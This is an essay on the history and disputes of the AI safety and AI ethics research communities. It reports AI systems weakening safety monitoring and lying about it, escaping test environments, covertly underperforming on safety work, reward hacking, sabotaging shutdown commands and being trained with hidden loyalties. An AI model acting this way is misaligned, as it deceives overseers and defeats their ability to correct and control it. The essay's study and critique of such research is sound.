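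Computer scientists explained how such a machine might come about and how to study parts of the problem on existing machines. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on early computers, suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, turned the founders' worries into five technical problems, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts. One was reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Also in 2016, OpenAI described a program that had learned to score well in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without ever finishing the race.

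Others had described the danger before the founders did. Beard and Torres trace the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in Science that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we have given it the purpose we really want. But neither started a research community. The founders kept working on the problem for years while most academics considered it "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer.

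### How the community sustains itself

The fullest study of this milieu is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. According to CITP, the university's technology policy center, they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the Princeton study's method as an ethnography of web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed says in the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the team started in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund.

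Ahmed and colleagues identify four practices that sustain the community. Web forums give newcomers a place to discuss AI risk, and career advisers point them to jobs. Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Researchers share papers quickly, often on the community's own forums and without peer review. Prize competitions attract outsiders to the community's questions. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed earnest, though some effective altruists she had met earlier denied belonging to the movement while wearing its merchandise.

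The study gives a good account of how the community recruits people and spreads ideas. But it has no comparison group, and other young fields also have job boards, prizes and a few books that everyone reads. The study can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed, or whether its members are wrong about AI.

Beard and Torres divide research on existential risk into three overlapping waves. The first, in the early 2000s, was transhumanist. Its members wanted humanity to reach a technological utopia and studied what could prevent that. They were fond of abstract arguments such as the doomsday argument, though most outsiders remain skeptical of it. It treats each of us as a random sample of all humans who will ever live. Suppose we initially thought a total of 200 billion people was as likely as 100 trillion. Because somewhat fewer than 100 billion people have lived so far, the argument implies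 that the smaller total is 500 times as likely as the larger one.

The second wave came with effective altruism after 2009 and brought most of the money. In the third, people from fields such as disaster studies and environmental science looked less at single causes and more at how societies become vulnerable. Beard and Torres say that many scholars moved between the waves without noticing much change in their thinking, so the waves are better for sorting ideas than for sorting people. They also think the first wave's values narrowed its research to a few technological dangers, though those values did not necessarily make its claims false.

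### The eugenics critique

Émile Torres, one of the two, used to be a longtermist and now considers the view dangerous. In 2024 Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and AI ethics researcher, published a much harsher history. They group transhumanism, Extropianism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and two related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental task, is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

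*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's case, which draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about money and projects, and histories of eugenics. The first eugenicists tried to control who had children. From the 1990s, a second wave hoped to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technologies. Gebru and Torres connect the two through transhumanism, which eugenicists helped develop. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society.

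Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ in today's movements. One of the clearest examples is a 1996 email to the Extropians list in which Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologized in 2023. Gebru and Torres see the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction as parts of the same belief in AGI. They argue that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for harm they are already doing. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, makes the same charge. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adopts their history of these movements and criticizes companies for writing their own safety frameworks without consulting the public.

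Brennan replies that the seven movements do not form one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. They share some assumptions about technology, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people make AI a priority depends on whether they think it could kill everyone within 30 years.

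Where an idea came from also does not settle whether it is true. Wiener reached part of the founders' conclusion decades earlier through his work on automatic machines, and the validity of the off-switch argument does not depend on who makes it. The history is better evidence of what the founders neglected. They pictured harm to humanity as a whole, so they had little reason to ask who would suffer first, a question that AI ethics researchers took up.

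### The reporting on insularity

In 2025 Transformer examined how closed the field had become. Researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often work, live and socialize with one another, and depend on a small circle of donors. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, even people who work in AI alignment must first win the trust of existing members. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

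They also had practical reasons to skip the usual venues. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI, and overworked reviewers sometimes leave the job to a chatbot. But researchers who skip these venues can waste effort. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering known methods. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that the field long excluded the public deliberately, because private meetings with executives and officials seemed more useful.

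Insiders share some of these worries. Eight of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field was too insular, and four thought too many of its members deferred to a few leaders. The interviewer sought a variety of opinions, so these numbers don't show how common the complaints are.

Insularity does not always make researchers more alarmed. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Commercial interests there pushed against the founders' threat model.

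### What the founders got right

By late 2026 AI companies were themselves reporting behavior that earlier researchers had mostly imagined. OpenAI had published a series of cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, misbehaved. In October, ABC News reported, the company described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, including one that then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a new model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

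Cheating on tasks, which testers now find in many agents, fits the founders' argument best. Developers reward high scores, and the agents get them in ways nobody intended. The cases of weakened monitoring look like resistance to correction, though OpenAI said they might be "benign" over-persistence and that it had no satisfying explanation. The poor safety research fits less well. The founders had feared that a machine would deceive its developers, but OpenAI associated the poor research with the model's ethical doubts, and a machine that cares only about paper clips would have none. None of these agents gained lasting power over people.

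Researchers can also read too much into such behavior. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming AI to studies from the 1970s in which researchers thought they had taught apes language. They warned that a small group of scientists who expect rogue behavior may be too quick to see it. This applies less to OpenAI's reports, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures, but it is still a good reason to check explanations based on a machine's motives.

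### What they got wrong

The founders were much less successful at predicting how people would build AI. Jamie Bernardi, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, said they had expected an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles and try to maximize a reward. Modern systems begin by learning from huge amounts of human writing. Bernardi argued that if such a system seeks power, it may have learned to do so from people rather than by calculating that power would serve its goals.

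Alex Turner, another of the experts, had helped prove a theorem about when optimal behavior tends to involve seeking power, but he thought the field trusted long chains of reasoning and loose analogies too much. Bostrom, for example, had warned that rewarding a system would teach it to care only about the reward. Turner replied that this might happen in some systems but was not inherent to the training method. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the early theorists on the grounds that they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, which explains why they worked on theory but not why some of them were so confident in it.

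The sharpest dispute is over whether AI would understand what people want. In a 2007 story, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes. A man asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building, which throws her out. He would have to add that she must be alive, then unhurt, and so on through everything he cares about. The story seemed to show that nobody could write all of this down.

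In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made this problem much easier. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, could tell that the explosion was a terrible way to grant the wish, and could judge many other outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett concluded that the founders had overestimated how hard it would be to express human values in a form a machine could use, and that they should be less pessimistic.

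Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to misunderstand people. The hard part, he said, was making it care about what it understood. *Superintelligence* supports him, since Bostrom wrote there that an AI might know its programmers had meant something else and still pursue the goal they gave it. Barnett answered that the founders had treated getting a usable description of human values as a major obstacle, and that developers now had one. He said he had not accused the founders of predicting ignorant machines.

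Later evidence supports part of each position. In 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, caught an OpenAI model cheating on programming tasks. When METR asked whether it had done what the user wanted, the model answered no. It could recognize the user's intention but had ignored it, which is the gap Yudkowsky described. But developers can also use one model's judgment to train another, which nobody could do in 2007, so Barnett is right that one obstacle has shrunk. How much this helps depends on the judging model, because a more capable system may learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly approves.

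## What later entrants added to the study of AI risk

AI ethics took shape in the 2010s, while AI safety was becoming an established field. AI ethics researchers study discrimination, lack of accountability and other harms from AI systems already in use. Other newcomers, and some of the founders' colleagues, drew attention to dangers that do not require a rogue AI.

### Civil rights groups and the first audits

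In February 2014 a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP published principles for the use of big data. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), national civil and human rights groups had never before spoken publicly about what big data meant for communities of color and women. Later that year, Rieke, Robinson and Yu pointed out in *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* that computers were making more and more decisions about jobs, housing and criminal justice, so arguments about civil rights were increasingly about software. In October the coalition's organizers and two research institutes brought together activists, officials, companies and researchers in Washington (Data & Society, *Data & Civil Rights*, 2014).

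Computer scientists had meanwhile started a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. It grew into a conference now called FAccT, which *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) dates to 2017. Interest rose after the news organization ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict who would commit another crime. In 2016 it reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labeled Black people high risk about twice as often as white people. The company that made the program replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

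An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the program catches 80 percent of the future offenders, and 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, wrongly flagging 10 of the 50 who would not reoffend, or 20 percent. In the second group it flags 20 people, wrongly flagging 4 of the 80 who would not reoffend, or 5 percent. Someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, even though the program is equally accurate for both groups by the company's measure. Mathematicians soon proved that no imperfect program can avoid such conflicts when the groups' rates differ, so people must decide which kind of fairness matters more.

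Other researchers tested commercial products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted what patients would cost instead of how sick they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were.

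AI safety researchers had the training to test AI products for discrimination, and anyone could buy some of those products. But people with other contacts and concerns ran the tests first, which is good evidence that milieu mattered. It is weaker evidence that safety researchers overlooked the problem, because many of them knew about discrimination and ranked extinction above it.

AI ethics also had a narrow base. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 224 papers in the conference's proceedings from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 69 percent dealt with fairness and only 17 percent with long-term impact, a category in which trust and disinformation were the most common subjects. Only 23 papers used original real-world data, and many of the others relied on a few public datasets, including the one from ProPublica's investigation. Of the 54 community members who described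 their politics in a survey, two-thirds chose "liberal" and none chose conservative or libertarian. Only 60 of the 918 people approached answered the survey, so it is a rough guide.

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues surveyed papers from FAccT and the other main AI ethics conference. Most either only implied that AI harmed anyone or did not mention harm at all. They made this criticism as insiders, publishing it at FAccT itself.

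### How far apart the two communities are

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the split between safety and ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then looked at who had written papers together. Their main measure was homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people from the same camp, which was 83.1 percent.

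That number has to be compared with a baseline, because some links would stay within a camp by chance. Among authors with at least two papers who had written on only one of the subjects, 55 percent were in safety and 45 percent in ethics. If they had paired up at random, about half of the links would have been within a camp (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51). Roytburg and Miller made two more careful baselines, called null models. In one, they kept the network and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links went to. They repeated each procedure a thousand times, and the real network was clearly more divided than the randomized ones.

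The division is real, but 83.1 percent probably overstates it. Authors are labeled by their papers, so writing a safety paper together moves both coauthors toward the safety label. Shuffling the labels removes both this automatic resemblance and any real preference for one's own camp, so shuffling cannot separate the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had written on both safety and ethics. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent with a calculation that uses only two camps, which means it either left out these mixed authors or assigned each to one camp.

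Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels the figure was 52.9 percent, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network, in which a few professors co-author papers with many people.

### Eight papers out of 2,182

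In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race, 6 of them only to describe a dataset, and none named Black communities. About 11 percent of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

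Silva and Oduro chose their definition of safety before they started. It covers work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, which is roughly how the leading AI companies use the word in their safety policies. A paper on racial bias in a language model would normally count as ethics rather than safety. They acknowledge that the shortage of safety papers about race therefore partly results from their definition.

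Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety much more broadly, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that the usual boundary leaves bias, privacy and the private concentration of power at the margins for no good reason, and that it affects who gets to advise governments. If we apply their definition to Silva and Oduro's data, all 6,408 safety and ethics papers count as safety, and 450 of them, or 7 percent, mention race. The narrow definition, applied to the same papers, gives 0.4 percent.

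Some of the evidence in *Whose Safety?* doesn't depend on the definition. Several papers found that filters meant to remove toxic language, a standard safety measure, worked badly for speakers of African American English. The papers treated this as an ethics problem. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in safety terms. "Blind spot" is a fair term if a safety measure injures people and safety researchers leave the injury to another field.

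But by the same data, safety researchers would also appear to neglect the danger that most concerned their founders, since only 28 of the 2,182 papers covered scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Safety researchers publish much of that work on forums and company websites, which Silva and Oduro did not search. Some work on race may be missing for the same reason.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and reached a more flattering conclusion, that safety research is much broader than its association with extinction suggests. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and others dealt with hacking or with robots that must learn without breaking things. But the search was for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", which also finds papers by engineers who may never have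 heard of the founders. The review therefore shows that the subject is broad, but not that the founding community broadened.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, the same two researchers later compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that 95.4 percent did not seriously engage with the other field (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). Only 59 papers tried to combine the concerns of both, and 32 attacked the other side's whole approach. Most papers in any field don't engage with neighboring fields, so the 95.4 percent is less alarming than it sounds. The overlap in subject matter is more informative. Researchers in both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, what a benchmark really measures and how to teach a system what people value. Ethics researchers tend to ask whose values those are, while safety researchers ask how to make the system follow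 them.

### Harm that builds up slowly

The founders mostly imagined a decisive event in which a machine becomes powerful and takes over. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who has worked on both ethics and safety, describes another route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which first appeared in 2024. Manipulation, surveillance, insecure computers and economic disruption could each weaken society a little, until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. On this view, research on present harms is also research on existential risk.

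*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how people could lose control even if no machine rebelled. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do the work, they have less reason to serve people. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that depends on the winning companies has less reason to listen to voters. People might not notice the change because it could be gradual. If machines took over 5 percent of the remaining human decisions each year, no year would look like a turning point, but after 30 years people would make only about 21 percent of the decisions they make now (0.95^30).

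One objection is that people could ask well-behaved AI systems to warn them and help them resist. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who slowed down alone would lose out to competitors, and that the institutions through which people might object would also be changing. Whether they are right depends on how much human labor AI replaces and how well voters can act before they lose their leverage, and no one can yet measure either.

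The idea came from within the community. Kulveit had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and one of his co-authors, David Duvenaud, had worked on safety at Anthropic. In 2019 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had published *What Failure Looks Like* on the community's own forum. He described a world that gets better at improving whatever it can measure, such as the rate of reported crime, but slowly loses the ability to achieve what people wanted, such as less crime. Even Bostrom's 2002 paper had a category called "whimpers", which included the slow erosion of human values by evolution. Philosophers of technology, such as Jacques Ellul in the 1950s, had worried much earlier that societies might gradually lose control of their tools.

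The founding community recognized the risk of gradual harm but ranked it below sudden takeover for about two decades, perhaps because a single machine with a wrong goal is a much neater problem for mathematicians and programmers than a whole economy.

### A few people with obedient machines

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants would solve the founders' main problem, but it would also be very useful to a dictator. People who plan a coup normally need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many coups fail because enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace people with systems loyal only to him, or someone at an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that an army later buys. A small group might also keep the most capable models to itself and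 use them to plan and hack.

Their remedies include independent checks for hidden loyalties, rules that stop AI systems from helping with illegal seizures of power, and access to the strongest models for more than one institution. Shared access conflicts with a common safety proposal to keep dangerous models in as few hands as possible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar conflict in the papers that engage with both fields. Researchers who worry about misuse favor careful, staged release of models, while those who worry about power ask who controls the models and who can afford them.

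Davidson and his co-authors work at Forethought, a research group with close ties to effective altruism, so they were insiders too. Bostrom had mentioned the danger in 2002, when he wrote that a small group could form a lasting world government if it controlled the first superintelligent machine and chose its goals. Fear of this outcome also helped create OpenAI. In a 2017 email later made public in a lawsuit, two of its founders reminded Elon Musk that they had set out to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and objected to a plan that could have given him that kind of control.

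For years, researchers did far more technical work on making AI obedient than on who would give it orders. Donors and founders may have found it uncomfortable to treat AI companies as potential usurpers while financing or joining them, although I know of no document that proves this influenced their choices. AI ethics researchers had fewer such ties and wrote more about the power of technology companies, but they were mostly concerned with markets, workers and elections. The idea that corporate power could lead to a coup came from people who already took superhuman AI seriously.

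### Psychological harm to users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed in the 1960s that people confided in ELIZA, his simple chatbot. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He later wrote that brief contact with the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that modern chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. Neither man belonged to the AI safety community. In 2021 a team led by Laura Weidinger at DeepMind had already listed excessive trust in humanlike chatbots among the risks of language models. The team worked on ethics inside a company founded partly out of concern for safety.

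Safety researchers had meanwhile found part of the mechanism. By 2022 a team at Anthropic was measuring sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Human raters often prefer agreement, so training on their ratings can encourage it. The researchers worried mainly that a flattering model would mislead the people supervising it. They paid less attention to a lonely or delusional user who might talk to it all night. The lists of risks that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compiled still divide the problem, putting sycophancy under safety and emotional overreliance under ethics.

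Methods help explain why. A researcher can test sycophancy on a computer in an afternoon, but has to study people to find out whether it hurts them. In Silva and Oduro's data, about 1 percent of safety papers included a study of people, compared with about 10 percent of ethics papers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds valued studies of people less than social researchers did, but every group wanted more of them than it carried out. Time and money were the main obstacles. One interviewee had given up on a $300,000 experiment with human subjects, while another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. A theoretical researcher avoided such studies because she thought colleagues would dismiss them as women's work.

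The evidence of harm is still incomplete. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it, so their loneliness may have come first. Later that year OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intentions. The estimate does not measure whether the chatbot helps or harms them.

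Courts are now examining individual cases. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

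Of the three dangers, this one comes closest to being a blind spot in AI safety. Outsiders described it first, the means to study it existed, and safety researchers worked on a closely related problem without asking how it affected ordinary users. However, researchers at AI companies contributed some of the early warnings and much of the data.

### The comparison with talking apes

Later entrants also challenged how safety researchers handle evidence. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, take scheming seriously as a possible danger. They compare research on scheming with the ape-language studies mainly to criticize its methods.

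A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase, though she might have signed for the water and then for the bird. They lived with the animals and wrote down the most impressive moments, but did not estimate how often such combinations would occur by chance. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace, an insider who had hoped that his own chimpanzee would learn to talk, recorded every session, and these better records changed his mind. The videos showed that the trainers were cueing the animal without realizing it, and its longest "sentence", 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

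Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on AI. In one study of "sandbagging", where a model hides what it can do, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers and it did, which may only show that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, which is hard to explain away. But the researchers also counted some unexpected moves as attempted cheating, and those could have been bad chess. In other experiments, researchers gave a model two conflicting goals, one of them sinister, and reported that it sometimes chose the sinister one. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better might waver in the same way, without anyone considering it dangerous.

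Safety researchers can reply that they often need only show that something is possible. An engineer who finds one way for a reactor to melt down does not have to prove that it happens often. This is a good reason to publish an alarming example, but it does little to support the claim that models in general are "willing" to scheme.

One dispute shows the community correcting itself. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a command to shut down to finish a set of math problems. Two safety researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. Palisade then fixed this flaw by running more experiments with clearer instructions, but some models still interfered, in the most extreme case 97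 percent of the time.

Such checks may be unusual. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations. The sample was very small, and only one person judged the papers. The misconduct by AI models that companies reported in 2026 is evidence against another part of the criticism, because some of it happened during real work rather than in a scenario researchers had written to tempt a model.

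### Did AI ethics underestimate progress?

The habits that helped AI ethics researchers find present harms could also have led them to expect too little of future systems. An auditor studies a product that already exists, and the most newsworthy result is that it fails. Publishing also takes time. Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete alone doubles every seven months. At that rate, an audit published two years after its tests describes a system limited to tasks about a tenth as long as current systems can complete.

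*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, described language models as stitching words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Many readers took this to mean that such models would never do much reasoning. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues complained that debates about AI assume that it works when much of it doesn't. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite that paper as an example of ethics researchers rejecting fears about loss of control because those fears presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. That objection is much weaker now that agents have broken out of their developers' test environments.

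Yet Raji and colleagues were right about many of the products on sale in 2022, and false claims about a hospital or police system can hurt people regardless of what a laboratory's best model can do. Bender and Gebru also treated large language models as a serious social danger almost two years before ChatGPT. They warned that fluent text would lead people to see a mind behind it, which is close to what the lawsuits now allege. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. The company said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her.

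People with very different backgrounds underestimated progress too. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, had professional forecasters predict how well AI would do on a set of competition math problems by June 2022. Their median forecast was that it would get about 13 percent of them right, and the best model got 50 percent. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, AI safety's largest donor, estimated a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date ten years earlier. If people who were paid to forecast AI or worried about it full time also expected slower progress, the milieu of AI ethics can explain only part of that field's underestimate.

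The founders of AI safety had an advantage because they had assumed for decades that machines could surpass people. Rapid progress changed when they expected this to happen more than it changed what they studied. AI ethics researchers had to add new subjects, and many have. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found recent papers at the field's main conferences on tricking language models into ignoring their safeguards, poisoning their training data, and keeping the goals of AI agents in line with human values. They also warn against caricaturing ethics researchers as denying that AI is capable.
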